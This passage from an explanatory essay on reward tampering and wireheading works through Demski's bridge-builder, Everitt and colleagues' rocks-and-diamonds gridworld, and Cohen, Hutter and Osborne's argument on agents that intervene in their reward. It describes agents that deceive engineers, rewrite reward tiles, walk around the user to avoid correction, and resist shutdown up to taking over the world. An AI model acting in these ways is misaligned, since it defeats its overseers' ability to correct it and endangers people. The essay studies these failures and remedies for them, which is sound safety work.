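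The most demanding condition is that the reward function must interpret the belief state correctly. If it wrongly classifies some beliefs as representing a finished task, the agent can earn reward by getting into those belief states. Everitt and colleagues say that the beliefs are interpretable "at least in principle", since the agent has no reason to scramble them. But somebody still has to write or train a function that can identify which numbers in the belief state stand for diamonds in the goal.

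### The bridge builder

In *Stable Pointers to Value II*, Abram Demski considers how a machine could learn such a function. He describes a system that learns to build bridges. Its designers use examples of successful and unsuccessful bridge-building to train a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories. The system then acts to produce cases that the classifier accepts.

If the classifier takes camera images as input, the system can play a video of bridge-building in front of its camera. The designers can add that trick to the training data as a negative example, but they cannot foresee every other trick.

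Demski's next design is close to Hibbard's. The system learns a model of the world, trained only to predict well. Separately, it learns a classifier that takes the model's state as input, so the classifier has to find a condition on physical situations that separates the positive examples from the negative ones. When the system considers a new way of fooling itself that isn't among its negative examples, the classifier should reject the plan because it does not involve building a bridge.

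The design also handles changes to the model. If the system adopts a better theory of physics, it retrains the classifier on the original examples, now described in the new terms. Retraining would also solve the problem of the two models that store their beliefs in opposite orders.

### The goal that fits the labels too well

Suppose engineers record 1,000 scenes to train the classifier and label each one as a bridge or not a bridge. They hope the classifier will learn the condition "there is a bridge here", but it could instead learn "this is one of the scenes that the engineers recorded and labelled as a bridge". Demski points out that the second condition will always fit the labels at least as well as the first, because it describes how the labels came about. It covers only the scenes that people recorded and labelled for this system, not everything people would call a bridge.

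Negative examples do not help separate the two conditions. If the engineers add a video of a bridge and mark it as negative, both conditions reject it. The engineers would need a scene that contains a real bridge but that they had not marked as one. Marking that scene as negative would teach the classifier that a real bridge does not count. As Demski writes, "You can't label an example as both positive and negative!", and if they mark the scene as positive, it fits the labelling condition again.

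Mistakes in the labels make the problem worse. Suppose the engineers mislabel 10 of their 1,000 scenes. The intended condition, with an allowance for 1 per cent error, gives the actual labels a probability of about 2<sup>−81</sup>, while the labelling condition gives them a probability of 1. If the system scores conditions as Hibbard's agent scores models, it will choose the labelling condition unless that condition takes at least 81 more bits to write down. With 10,000 scenes and the same error rate, the margin grows to about 808 bits, so more data of the same quality favours the wrong goal.

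If the labels contain no mistakes, both conditions fit them perfectly, and training selects the shorter one. That may well be the intended condition, but the training data doesn't guarantee it. A detailed model of the world already contains the engineers and their data files, so pointing to an entry in a file might take fewer bits than describing everything that makes a structure a bridge.

A reader of the post asked whether this was just overfitting, as if a system that learned to play the piano in a green room had concluded that the room must be green. Engineers can fix that problem by training the system in other rooms, but a similar fix won't work for the labelling problem because every training example has a label.

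The table shows how three plans would score under each of three goals if the system applied the labelling condition to new scenes as well as old ones.

| Plan | Camera shows a bridge | There is a bridge | Engineers marked the scene as a bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build a bridge in view of the camera, with no engineers present | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |
| Play a video of a bridge to the camera | Succeeds | Fails | Fails |
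| Trick the engineers into marking an empty river as a bridge | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |

All three goals are compatible with a perfect model of the world. The agent that tricks the engineers knows that there is no bridge over the river. Hibbard's reply about the pistol does not help here, because this agent makes no factual mistakes that would reveal the problem early. It would build good bridges as long as that was the easiest way to get the engineers to mark them. A more accurate model can make the problem worse, because the labelling condition could not be defined over a crude model that left out the engineers.

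Hibbard's proposal supports the reference account, since it removes the agent's reason to fool its camera. But a goal about the model can still refer to the wrong part of it. Hibbard's specifications have this weakness, because a description that matches a bridge may also match something that reliably accompanies bridges in the designers' examples.

An agent with the bridge goal would leave the engineers alone, while an equally capable agent with the labelling goal would deceive them. A defender of the exploitation account could say that the labels were correct and that the agent rationally pursued a goal that fitted all of them. This is true if "correctly specified" means right on every training example, but it does not explain why the two agents would behave differently.

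### Asking people about imaginary bridges

In Demski's third design, the system again learns a model by prediction and a goal from labelled examples, but people also judge its hypotheses about the goal. The system tries to anticipate those judgements when it chooses between hypotheses. Demski is not sure exactly how this should work, but in one version the system makes up cases and asks people to classify them.

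Suppose an imaginary case describes a world with no people, where a machine has put a bridge across a river. A person reading the description, who is outside that world, says that this is a bridge. The intended condition agrees with that judgment, but the labelling condition does not, because nobody in that world has labelled anything. A real training example cannot separate the two conditions in this way, because the engineers who label the bridge are in the same world as the bridge.

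A subtler wrong hypothesis, such as "anything that people accept when the system asks them about it", could survive this test because it fits every answer people give about real or imaginary cases. To reject it, they would have to look at the hypothesis itself and see that it is about their answers. Demski expects something like this. He writes that a change of perspective can make a whole series of patches unnecessary, but that designers may then end up making new patches "on a higher level".

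People can judge a hypothesis only if they understand it, and the system expresses its hypotheses in terms of a model it learned for itself. Demski calls the task of explaining such models to people "its own pandora's box". *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* (2026) returns to his post and describes a similar obstacle for agents that choose plans by a supervisor's approval. It argues that a human could not literally inspect those plans, because they depend on an inscrutable world model and there would be billions or trillions of them. The agent would need a learned substitute for the human, which might judge plans differently than the human would.

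Goals should be easier to check than plans in one respect, because people could approve a goal once and the agent could then use it to judge any number of plans. But the hypotheses would be just as hard to read. And if designers trained a substitute judge on people's recorded verdicts, the substitute could learn to predict the recording process, which would recreate the original problem.

Even a case that a person can understand may mislead them when they judge it. *The Pointers Problem* imagines an AI that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. One world contains a genocide that none of the pictures show, so the person ranks that world as highly as a peaceful one. The person marks down worlds only when the pictures include news reports of mass graves, so the AI may conclude that the person wants killings kept out of the news.

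The post traces this to a more general difficulty. People value things they have to infer, such as other people's happiness, and they want those things to exist in reality, not only in their estimates. But their concepts belong to their own models of the world, and an AI's more accurate model may contain nothing that corresponds to them. Someone who cares about the happiness of ghosts can answer questions about imaginary ghosts consistently, but the AI will find nothing in the real world that those answers describe. The post is more hopeful about concepts such as "tree". Examining one tree gives information about others, so even an alien could recognise the pattern the word refers to. Bridges are presumably more like trees than ghosts in this respect.

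Human review also conflicts with Everitt and colleagues' assumption that the agent's predictive model affects the world only through the agent's actions. If people read the model to decide which goal to approve, the model also affects the world through them. The result then no longer rules out that the agent could gain by influencing its own model, and therefore what those people read.

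## The rocks-and-diamonds gridworld: an agent that can rewrite its reward function

The bridge builder goes wrong when its goal is about the wrong feature of the world. An agent whose reward function is correct in every situation can still go wrong if it can replace that function with one that gives more reward. In some versions of Super Mario, for example, a certain sequence of moves inside the game lets the player run arbitrary code, which a capable agent could use to set its own score. Everitt and colleagues study this kind of tampering in a small grid of rocks and diamonds, where the agent can change what each object is worth by walking over a tile. This gridworld is the best case for the exploitation account, because the agent gains by changing the reward function even when the designers have written it flawlessly.

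### Paths from decision to reward

Everitt and colleagues use *causal influence diagrams* to look for instrumental goals, which are events an agent could bring about to raise its observed reward. In these diagrams, squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for the rewards it tries to maximise, and circles for everything else. A solid arrow means one thing can affect another. A dotted arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides.

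Influencing something can be an instrumental goal only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from a decision to a reward. For the tile robot, one path runs from its decision through the tiles and the camera picture to the reward. Another goes through the lens instead of the tiles, so covering the lens may be an instrumental goal.

Suppose the reward depended directly on the tiles. The lens could still affect the reward, but only by changing what the robot sees and therefore what it does next. When something can affect the reward only through the agent's later actions, the agent's only reason to influence it is to make it more informative. The robot might therefore wipe its lens, but it would have no reason to cover it.

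A diagram can rule out an instrumental goal but cannot establish one, because an arrow means only that an effect is possible. For example, if a reward function already returns the maximum in every state, the agent has nothing to gain by changing it, even though the diagram still shows a path through it.

### A reward function made of floor tiles

The grid contains one diamond, two rocks and a goal area. The agent pushes an object by walking into it. One special tile holds the value of a diamond, *d*, and another holds the value of a rock, *r*. Each value is either +1 or −1. At every step the agent observes the reward

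*R* = *d* × (diamonds in the goal area) + *r* × (rocks in the goal area)

The user wants diamonds and not rocks, so the intended reward has *d* = +1 and *r* = −1. The reward function starts out reversed, with *d* = −1 and *r* = +1. If the agent steps on a value tile, that value flips. If it steps on the user's tile, the user sets both values correctly. The user assumes the agent will not avoid the user's tile or step on the value tiles, in which case the user will soon correct the mistake.

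A standard reinforcement-learning agent breaks this assumption. It sets both values to +1 and pushes all three objects into the goal area, which earns it 1 + 2 = 3 per step, while the intended reward is 1 − 2 = −1. In the diagram, the agent's decision has one path to the reward through the objects and another through the reward function. Everitt and colleagues' Claim 1 is that a standard agent *may* have an instrumental goal to tamper with its reward function. The diagram shows only that such a goal is possible, and the gridworld gives an example of an agent that has it.

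Tampering can raise the agent's reward even after the initial mistake in its reward function is corrected. Suppose the agent has already met the user, so the function is correct, and has pushed the diamond into the goal area for a reward of 1 per step. It can then flip the rock tile and push in both rocks, raising its reward to 3 per step. The slower tile robot kept cleaning because covering its lens would have taken too much time away from cleaning. This agent loses no reward by tampering, because the diamond keeps earning 1 per step in the meantime and there is no other reward to collect without tampering.

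DeepMind's *ai_safety_gridworlds*, a collection of test environments, includes a version with no user, where the reward function starts out correct. Its default layout has one diamond and three rocks. An agent that brings only the diamond gets a reward of 1 per step. If it flips the rock switch and brings everything, it observes a reward of 4 per step, while the intended reward is −2.

Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, trained agents on a similar grid where words on the floor describe the reward function and the agent can push them around, an idea from the puzzle game *Baba Is You*. The words initially reward diamonds, but the grid has more rocks, so the agent can earn more by moving the reward word and collecting rocks. A standard agent quickly learned to do this. It earned more reward than a second agent that left the words alone, but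 it was much worse at collecting diamonds, so choosing between them by reward would have favored the wrong agent.

### Judging plans by the present reward function

Designers could try to isolate or encrypt the reward function, but Everitt and colleagues expect a sufficiently capable agent to get around most defences. They prefer to change the agent's objective. The second agent in the experiment used *current-reward-function optimisation*, a method they trace to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2007 work on agents that can rewrite any part of their own code. It predicts possible futures and scores all of them with its current reward function.

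If *S*<sub>*t*</sub> is the state at step *t* and *Θ*<sub>*t*</sub> is the reward function installed at that step, a standard agent planning at step *k* maximises the expected value of

Σ<sub>*t*</sub> *R*(*S*<sub>*t*</sub>; *Θ*<sub>*t*</sub>)

over the later steps, whereas a current-reward agent maximises the expected value of

Σ<sub>*t*</sub> *R*(*S*<sub>*t*</sub>; *Θ*<sub>*k*</sub>)

The two agents' formulas differ only in one subscript, which sets whether the agent rates future states with the reward values in force then or with today's. Suppose both agents start with the right values, *d* = +1 and *r* = −1, and each considers flipping the rock tile and bringing all three objects. The standard agent rates the result at 3 per step, because it uses the values after the flip. The current-reward agent rates it at −1, because it uses today's values, so it brings only the diamond and gets 1.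 It would get more if today's values were higher, but it can't change them, because they were set before it acted.

This method requires *query access*, which means the agent can find out what its reward function would return for a state it has only imagined. A standard agent receives only the reward for its current state. Everitt, Kumar and Hutter provided query access by telling the agent how the words on the floor describe the reward function. Their agent learned to predict how many rocks and diamonds would be in the goal area, and maximised whichever count the current words specified. If it pushed the reward word by accident, it could switch to collecting rocks.

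An agent whose objective can change may work against itself. It might spend several steps pushing rocks into the goal area, meet the user, and then push the rocks out to make room for diamonds. Everitt and colleagues call this time-inconsistency (TI) and consider two kinds of agent that respond to it differently.

A *TI-considering* agent predicts that its later actions will follow whatever reward function it has then. If it starts with the function that rewards rocks, it foresees that meeting the user would make it stop collecting them. It therefore walks around the user, stays off the value tiles and collects both rocks, for an observed reward of 2 and an intended reward of −2. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that agents would protect their objectives for similar reasons.

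Claim 2 is that the only instrumental goal such an agent may have for its reward function is to preserve it. The claim needs three assumptions:

- The function is *private*, which means it affects the world only through the agent's actions.
- It is *uninformative*, which means it reveals nothing about how the world will respond to those actions.
- It is *state-based*, which means it scores the state of the world and ignores which reward function the agent will have at that time.

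If an assumption fails, the agent may have another reason to change its reward function. If others can read the function, the agent might alter it to convince them that it will cooperate. It might also alter the function to see how the user reacts, if the reaction would reveal something useful.

A *TI-ignoring* agent plans as if its current reward function will guide all its future actions. The idea comes from Orseau and Stuart Armstrong's work on agents that people can safely interrupt. Claim 3 is that this agent has no instrumental goal to influence its reward function, provided the function is private and state-based. In the grid, the user stands on the direct route to the rocks, and the agent gains nothing from a detour, so it walks over the user's tile. The user corrects the reward function, and from the next step the agent works to bring the diamond. Its observed and intended rewards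 both end up at 1.

This success depends partly on the layout. The agent has no reason to avoid or visit the user, so if the user stood in a far corner, the agent would go straight to the rocks and the wrong reward function would stay in place. It would also step on a value tile if one lay on its route. Everitt and colleagues say the choice between the two designs depends on whether it matters more to protect the function from accidents or to let the user change it.

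Designers may make this choice without noticing. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses of two common learning algorithms, suggesting that some variants of SARSA may be naturally TI-considering, while Q-learning may be naturally TI-ignoring.

### Learning the reward function from the user

An agent can also plan for corrections without resisting them, if it treats them as evidence about something it cannot influence. A *direct-learning* agent tries to maximise the intended reward. It does not know the intended reward function, so it infers the function from what the user says. In the grid, an agent that knows the user is trustworthy visits the user as soon as possible and then brings the diamond.

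Claim 4 is that this agent's only instrumental goal for the user's data is to make it more informative about the intended function. The claim has the same assumptions as Claim 2: the data is private to the agent, the intended function does not affect how the world behaves, and rewards do not depend on the data.

The agent's behavior also depends heavily on how it interprets the data. Suppose it thinks the user is equally likely to want diamonds or rocks, and that each object in the goal area is worth 1 if wanted and −1 if not. If it asks and gets an honest answer, it expects to earn 1 from the diamond or 2 from the rocks, an average of 1.5. If it could trick the user into answering "rocks" and took that answer at face value, it would expect to earn 2, so it would use the trick. An agent that knew a tricked user would always answer "rocks" would learn nothing from the answer. It would still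 think the two rocks were as likely to be worth −2 as 2, an average of 0, so it would ask honestly.

The agent never observes the intended reward function, so it cannot learn the right interpretation from experience. Its designers have to specify how the user's behaviour relates to what the user wants. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) suggests deriving this relation by assuming that the user acts more or less rationally, but Everitt and colleagues point out that the assumption may not hold for data the agent has corrupted. An agent with the wrong interpretation may also dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative.

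Programmers can also build the wrong agent by accident. If the agent makes its best guess at the intended function from past data and then uses that guess to score imagined futures, it will be a TI-ignoring agent, because the scores leave out what it would learn along the way.

A *counterfactual* agent works out what reward function it would have had if it had followed a fixed, harmless policy, and maximises reward under that function. In the grid, the harmless policy is to go to the user and stay there. An agent that has learned how the user makes corrections can predict that this policy would have led to the function that rewards diamonds, so it brings the diamond.

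Claim 5 is that, under the three assumptions of Claim 2, this agent's only instrumental goal for its actual reward function is to make it more informative about the counterfactual one. The designers do not have to specify how to interpret the user, as long as the user makes corrections in a stable way that the agent can learn. However, the agent may ignore a real correction that the user would not have made under the harmless policy.

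Claims 4 and 5 give weaker guarantees than Claim 3, because in both cases the agent still has a reason to seek information. Everitt and colleagues warn that such an agent might forcefully interrogate the user. They suggest combining the approaches, so that the agent learns from the user but is TI-ignoring about changes to the learning process. If the learning went wrong, the user could then switch it off without the agent resisting.

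The table applies the reward formula to all five agents, once each has moved the objects it wants.

| Agent | What it does | Observed reward per step | Intended reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Makes both values +1 and brings everything | 3 | −1 |
| Current-reward, TI-considering | Avoids the user and brings both rocks | 2 | −2 |
| Current-reward, TI-ignoring | Walks over the user's tile and brings the diamond | 1 | 1 |
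| Direct-learning | Visits the user and brings the diamond | 1 | 1 |
| Counterfactual | Predicts the correction and brings the diamond | 1, or −1 if it never meets the user | 1 |

The TI-considering agent has the lowest intended reward, lower even than the standard agent, which brings the diamond along with the rocks. If the counterfactual agent takes a route around the user, the actual reward function still penalises diamonds, so the agent can do the task perfectly while observing −1 at every step.

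### Dewey's agents and the easy and hard problems

Current-reward agents resemble the observation-utility agents that Daniel Dewey proposed in *Learning What to Value* (2011). Observation-utility agents judge possible futures with a utility function. Dewey proposed them as an alternative to reinforcement learning, which he argued produces real-world agents whose goal is to maximise expected reward, and this goal does not match human goals. Alex Turner disputes that reinforcement-learning agents in general have the goal of maximising reward.

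Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, explain the difference by imagining a box that issues rewards. An agent that wants a high output from the box has a motive to hack it, even if the box punishes attempts. An observation-utility agent instead uses the unhacked box to score its plans, so a plan to hack the box scores badly. Demski and Garrabrant write that designers can try one defence after another with the first kind of agent, but that "the problem vanishes" when they switch to the second.

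Demski calls this the *easy problem* of wireheading. The *hard problem* arises when designers cannot build the evaluation into the agent, because what they want depends on a person's judgement. The agent might then gain by making the person easier to satisfy. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a drug that makes people care only about taking the drug. An agent that wanted to satisfy people's preferences could have a motive to give them the drug.

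Everitt equates the easy problem with what he calls reward-function tampering, and the hard problem with what he calls *feedback tampering*, which means interfering with how people train or correct the reward function. He also equates the current-reward agent with the observation-utility agent, and says sensor tampering does not fit into Demski's distinction.

In this grid, flipping a value tile is the easy problem, and walking around the user is the hard one. The TI-considering agent solves the easy problem, since it never flips a tile to raise its reward. But its solution gives it a motive for feedback tampering, because the user's correction would stop it from collecting rocks.

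Dewey also described an agent that is uncertain about its utility function and learns about it. *Value learners & wireheading* explains that the agent scores each possible future with the utility functions it would consider likely if that future came about. This makes it willing to learn, because it scores a future in which the user asks for diamonds mostly by how many diamonds that future contains. But the same rule can lead the agent to trick the user into giving a particular answer, if the agent would still believe that answer. Demski doubts that uncertainty about the utility function is enough to solve the hard problem.

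Claim 4 seems to rule out the drug as long as people's real preferences stay fixed, which the model assumes. The direct-learning agent's target is an intended function that its actions cannot change, so it gains nothing by giving people a drug that changes only what they ask for. If the drug also changed their real preferences, the diagram would need another arrow, from the agent's decision to the intended function, and the claim would no longer apply.

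### What makes a change tampering

Reinforcement-learning researchers usually describe a task as a *Markov decision process*, which consists of states, actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and a reward for each state. Everitt and colleagues point out that this description alone is not enough to identify reward-function tampering.

If we treat the value tiles as an ordinary part of the grid's state, the grid is a game with one fixed scoring rule, which multiplies the number of each kind of object by the value on its tile. An agent that sets both values to +1 and brings every rock and diamond to the goal area is playing that game well. Pinball has similar rules, because hitting certain targets makes later hits worth more, and a player who aims for those targets first isn't tampering with the machine.

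The agent's behaviour counts as tampering only because the designers interpret the two tiles as its reward function and the user expects the agent to leave them alone. The user's correction changes the same tiles, but the user intends that change.

Under this definition, an agent can tamper with its reward function and end up with a better one. Suppose that on its first few moves the agent steps once on each value tile. This turns the wrong function into the right one, as the user would have done. The agent has still tampered, because it broke the condition that it stay off the tiles.

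In *Defining AI wireheading*, Armstrong used the barometers to define wireheading as manipulating a narrow measurement channel. Everitt restated this in his own terms as "tampering with goal measurement". The criterion fits a covered lens better than it fits the value tiles, which set what the objects are worth but don't measure anything. It also depends on interpretation, because someone has to say what the channel is supposed to measure.

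Everitt's distinction between gaming and tampering has the same difficulty. To apply it, someone must decide where the process that computes the reward ends and the rest of the world begins.

Designers of a current-reward agent have to make the same decision. Suppose they start with the right values but misclassify one tile, telling the agent that only the diamond tile belongs to its reward function. The agent then treats the rock tile as part of the world, so it scores each plan using whatever rock value the plan would produce. Flipping the rock tile and bringing everything scores 3, while bringing the diamond alone scores 1, so the agent tampers again.

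The boundary of the reward function is easy to draw in a grid with two value tiles. For the hypothetical agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer, the designers would have a harder time deciding whether the reward function includes the receiver, the manufacturer's server and the employees who write the updates.

### Does current-reward optimisation repair the reference?

When the tiles start with the right values, the original reward function gives the intended reward for every arrangement of objects, including those the agent reaches by tampering. For example, it correctly scores a diamond and two rocks at −1. A standard agent still tampers, so the exploitation account is stronger here than it was for the tile robot, whose reward function returned 1.0 for a dirty floor when its lens was covered.

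The standard agent instead maximises the output of whatever reward function is installed at each step. A current-reward agent that starts with the same reward function, tiles and skill leaves the rock tile alone. The reference account requires this comparison between the two agents.

Demski compares the difference to the one between using a word and mentioning it. We use the word "cats" when we say that cats have whiskers, and mention it when we say that "cats" has four letters. Similarly, the current-reward agent uses its reward function to judge the world, while the standard agent treats the function as another part of the world it can change. The designers got the reward function right but put it into the wrong objective. If a defender of the exploitation account says the designers specified "the objective" correctly, that can only mean the reward function.

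Current-reward optimisation makes the agent's goal refer to objects in the world instead of a number, but they may be the wrong objects. The TI-considering agent's goal is about rocks. A false reading would not satisfy it, yet it tampers by avoiding the user. This is a problem for the narrow reference account, which says that tampering happens because the goal refers to the signal. A defender could broaden the account to cover any goal that refers to something other than what the designers meant. The broader account explains the agent that collects rocks, but it combines two errors that need different remedies. The designers can prevent an agent from pursuing the number by changing how it plans, whereas an agent that pursues rocks needs a different reward function.

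The exploitation account also fits this agent poorly, because the reward function the agent protects was wrong from the start. If the function had been right and a confused user had been about to change it to reward rocks, the TI-considering agent would have walked around the user in the same way, then brought the diamond. An observer who saw only the detour could not tell whether the agent was protecting a good reward function or a bad one.

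The TI-ignoring agent starts with the same mistaken goal and ends up with the right one because the user corrects it. The agent's design only removes its motives for interfering. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that preventing tampering does not solve the problem of specifying a good reward function. In the grid, the user can solve it by setting two tiles, because the user already knows what diamonds and rocks should be worth.

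## The number on the box: an agent that must infer its goal from reward

Most goals are harder to write down than the values of rocks and diamonds, so designers may only be able to reward the agent when things go well and leave it to work out what the rewards are for. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that an advanced agent in this position can reason well and still conclude that its goal is the reward itself.

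### Two hypotheses that fit every reward

In a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen describes a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera points at the box, a program reads the digits in the image, and the agent receives the result as its reward. Cohen assumes that the box is always right, which sets aside the problem of measuring how good the world is. The agent still has to learn how its actions affect its reward, because it starts without a model of the world.

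The agent can explain its past rewards in two ways. The box hypothesis, which Cohen calls the distal model, is that reward equals the number on the box. The camera hypothesis, his proximal model, is that reward equals the number the camera sees. The two hypotheses make different predictions only when these numbers differ, which never happens in ordinary operation, so more ordinary experience doesn't help the agent decide between them. If these are the only two hypotheses and the agent initially assigns the camera hypothesis a probability of 0.1, it will still assign it 0.1 after a million ordinary steps.

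The agent can settle the question by holding a piece of paper with a different number between the box and the camera. As The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* explains, the agent will then receive the number on the paper as its reward, so its past rewards will no longer all match the box.

The test favours the camera because the engineers built the program to pass on whatever the camera sees, so a change to the camera's view changes the reward even if the box stays the same. The agent could also compare the camera with the wire behind it, or the wire with a memory cell, and each test would favour the link closer to the agent. The designers meant the reward as a message about the world, but Cohen and colleagues conclude that the agent "can never disambiguate the message from the referent". It may decide that the sending of the reward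 itself satisfied the designers, and no observation can refute that.

### What the test costs

A calculation with invented numbers shows why an agent would test the camera hypothesis. Suppose the agent gives the hypothesis a probability of 0.1, earns a reward of 0.6 per step by honest work, and plans for 1,000 steps. It considers holding a card marked "1" in front of the camera for one step.

If the box hypothesis is true, the card does nothing, and the agent loses at most one step's reward of 0.6. This hypothesis has a probability of 0.9, so the expected loss is at most 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. If the camera hypothesis is true, the agent can leave the card in place for the rest of the 1,000 steps and receive 1 instead of 0.6 on each. It gains 0.4 × 1,000 = 400 with a probability of 0.1, so the expected gain is 40.

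More generally, let *p* be the probability of the camera hypothesis, *r* the honest reward per step and *T* the number of steps. The test is certain to be worthwhile if

*p* × (1 − *r*) × *T* > (1 − *p*) × *r*

With *r* = 0.6, the threshold for *p* falls quickly as the agent plans further ahead.

| Steps the agent plans for | Probability of the camera hypothesis above which the test pays |
|---|---|
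| 1 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 0.23 |
| 1,000 | 0.0015 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0000015 |

The first row matches the delusion-box threshold for an agent that earns nothing from a failed attempt. That threshold comes from comparing using the box throughout with never using it. An agent that can try a trick once, see what happens and go back to work needs far less confidence to try it.

### Six assumptions

In the Hear This Idea interview, Cohen listed six assumptions behind the argument:

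1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information.
3. It has no large initial bias towards the distal hypothesis, so it finds both hypotheses plausible.
4. Experiments cost it relatively little.
5. If it has a rich enough set of actions, it can probably find some way to take over the world.
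6. It can probably beat a less capable opponent at any game it is possible to win.

The first four lead the agent to run the test and adopt the camera hypothesis. The last two make the result dangerous. The Conversation explains that the agent would never stop trying to raise the probability that the camera will always see a 1. It could always use more energy to protect the camera from asteroids, cosmic rays or people, and people need some of that energy to live.

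The interviewers asked why the agent wouldn't just write the maximum into its own memory, which sounds easier than taking over the world. Cohen answered that people would notice and shut it down, so the agent would have to prevent that too. He doubts that the argument applies to an agent that is only somewhat advanced, because people would switch it off if it did anything that looked bad. An agent might therefore have already settled on the camera hypothesis and still behave well because it was too weak to get away with anything else.

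Cohen does not regard the assumptions as certain. He has designed an agent that violates the second one, though he expects ordinary progress in reinforcement learning to produce agents that satisfy it.

### Could simplicity favour the box?

The third assumption matters most, because an agent with a strong enough bias towards the box would never run the test. Cohen says this would happen with a chess-playing agent. "I get reward when I win" is much simpler than the hypothesis that a computer on some planet is simulating a chess game and issuing rewards. The agent would also struggle to test the second hypothesis through chess moves.

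Under a simplicity prior like Hibbard's, which halves a hypothesis's probability for every extra bit of length, an agent planning 1,000 steps ahead has no clear reason to test the camera hypothesis if it is at least ten bits longer than the box hypothesis. For an agent planning a million steps ahead, the threshold is 20 bits. The objection is therefore stronger than it first appears, because ten extra bits offset a thousandfold increase in how far the agent plans ahead.

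But the difference in length may be very small. Cohen points out that an agent doing useful work in the real world already has to understand cameras and computers, so it needs little extra description to specify that reward depends on what the camera records. The ten-bit margin also assumes that the agent must give up a full step's reward to run the test. If it could hold up the card without interrupting its work, it would lose nothing by testing, and any probability above zero would be enough to justify the test.

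Accidents weaken this defence further. Suppose a visitor walks past with a sign marked "1" and briefly blocks the camera's view of the box. The agent receives a reward of 1 while the box displays 0.6, so the box hypothesis is false as stated, however simple it is. A bias towards that hypothesis is safe only while the reward matches the display, or if the agent can explain the mismatch as a fault.

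One of the interviewers suggested that designers could deliberately cause such mismatches during training and tell the agent that those rewards did not count. Cohen replied that they would need a signal for this, such as a button. The agent could then adopt the hypothesis that reward follows the camera whenever nobody is pressing the button. That hypothesis fits all the data, much as the labelling hypothesis fitted every bridge. Cohen acknowledged that many such complications might make the camera hypothesis too long for the agent to consider, and said he would like researchers to look into it.

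### A third diagnosis

Neither account fits this case well. After the test, the agent pursues the camera reading, as we would expect from the reference account. But that account doesn't explain how the agent came to pursue it. The agent began by thinking its goal was more likely to be the number on the box, the designers sent the right reward at every step, and the agent drew a sound conclusion from what it saw. The exploitation account explains why the agent ran the test, but it assumes the designers specified the objective correctly. Here they specified none and left the agent to infer it.

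The third diagnosis is *underdetermined reference*. Every reward the designers sent was consistent with at least two goals, so the agent could not have determined from this evidence which one it should have, even with better reasoning.

A sceptic can reply that the agent's goal was always reward, and that it was unsure only about what caused the reward. The calculation supports this reading, because the agent counts each 1 it gets from the card as a full success. An agent that cared about the box would have ignored the card, since it had written the number on the card itself.

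Cohen treats saying that an agent believes reward comes from winning at chess as equivalent to saying that it wants to win at chess. He prefers the first wording because it draws attention to how strong a bias the agent would need. This does not fully answer the sceptic. To find out whether poor evidence can cause the failure without any desire for reward, we need an agent that uses reward only to learn about something else.

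### Reward as evidence of a hidden goal

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, by Everitt and Hutter, describes an agent that tries to maximise a utility function it does not know. A person who knows the function looks at the state of the world and issues a reward equal to that state's utility. The agent uses this reward to learn the function, but it may have altered its sensor.

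Using reward as evidence of the goal is not enough to prevent wireheading. Everitt and Hutter prove that, without further restrictions, the agent values each action exactly as an ordinary reward-maximiser would. This is because when it receives a reward of 1, it concludes that the current state has a utility of 1, even if it set the sensor to report 1.

The paper illustrates this with a chess player that can either lose or keep the game neutral. The agent thinks there is a 2/3 probability that losing is worth −1 and a 1/3 probability that it is worth 1. A neutral game is worth 0 either way. If the agent loses on purpose and fixes its sensor at 1, the reading rules out the possibility that losing is worth −1. The agent expects a utility of 1 from this plan and 0 from a neutral game, so it chooses the plan.

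Everitt and Hutter's remedy is to restrict the agent's actions. The agent can predict its reward either from its model of the world, which includes the sensor, or from its beliefs about the utility function. The two predictions should agree when the sensor is working, so the agent may take only actions that lead to states where they do agree. If it fixes the sensor at 1, its model predicts a reward of 1 with certainty, but its beliefs about utility give that reward a probability of only 1/3, so the restriction rules out this plan. Losing with an honest sensor has an expected value of 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the agent now prefers the neutral game.

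The agent can still learn under this restriction. Everitt and Hutter compare it to someone looking for milk. Deciding to open the fridge should not make you more confident that there is milk inside, but seeing the milk should. The restriction rules out actions like opening the fridge while holding a picture of milk in front of your eyes.

It would also rule out the card in most cases. Suppose the agent is sure that the world is mediocre and doesn't deserve a 1. Its model still gives at least a 0.1 probability that the card will produce a 1, so the predictions differ and the agent may not even run the test.

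In a small simulation, Everitt and Hutter gave two agents a choice of 20 states, each combining one of five conditions of the world with one of four sensor settings. The ordinary agent always picked a state where the sensor reported the maximum reward. In most configurations of the simulation, the restricted agent was allowed to choose only states with an accurate sensor.

The proof covers an agent that takes one action and receives one reward. The designers also have to supply beliefs about utility that match the agent's model wherever the sensor works. In the simulation, the agent derived these beliefs from two states in which the experimenters knew the sensor was accurate. The restriction removes the motive to tamper, but the agent could still tamper by accident. For example, a sensor stuck at 0 would pass the check in a neutral chess position, where both predictions are already 0.

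Unlike the agent in Cohen's case, the unrestricted chess player reasons badly, because it trusts a reading it has faked. The sceptic could still say that an agent with the right goal and sound reasoning would be safe.

### When no observation can settle the matter

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, studied how well any agent can do if some of its rewards may be false. In one example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then gives the maximum reward. In their model, a state is corrupt if its observed reward differs from its true reward. They measure an agent's *regret*, which is how much less true reward it collects than an agent that knew all the true rewards from the start.

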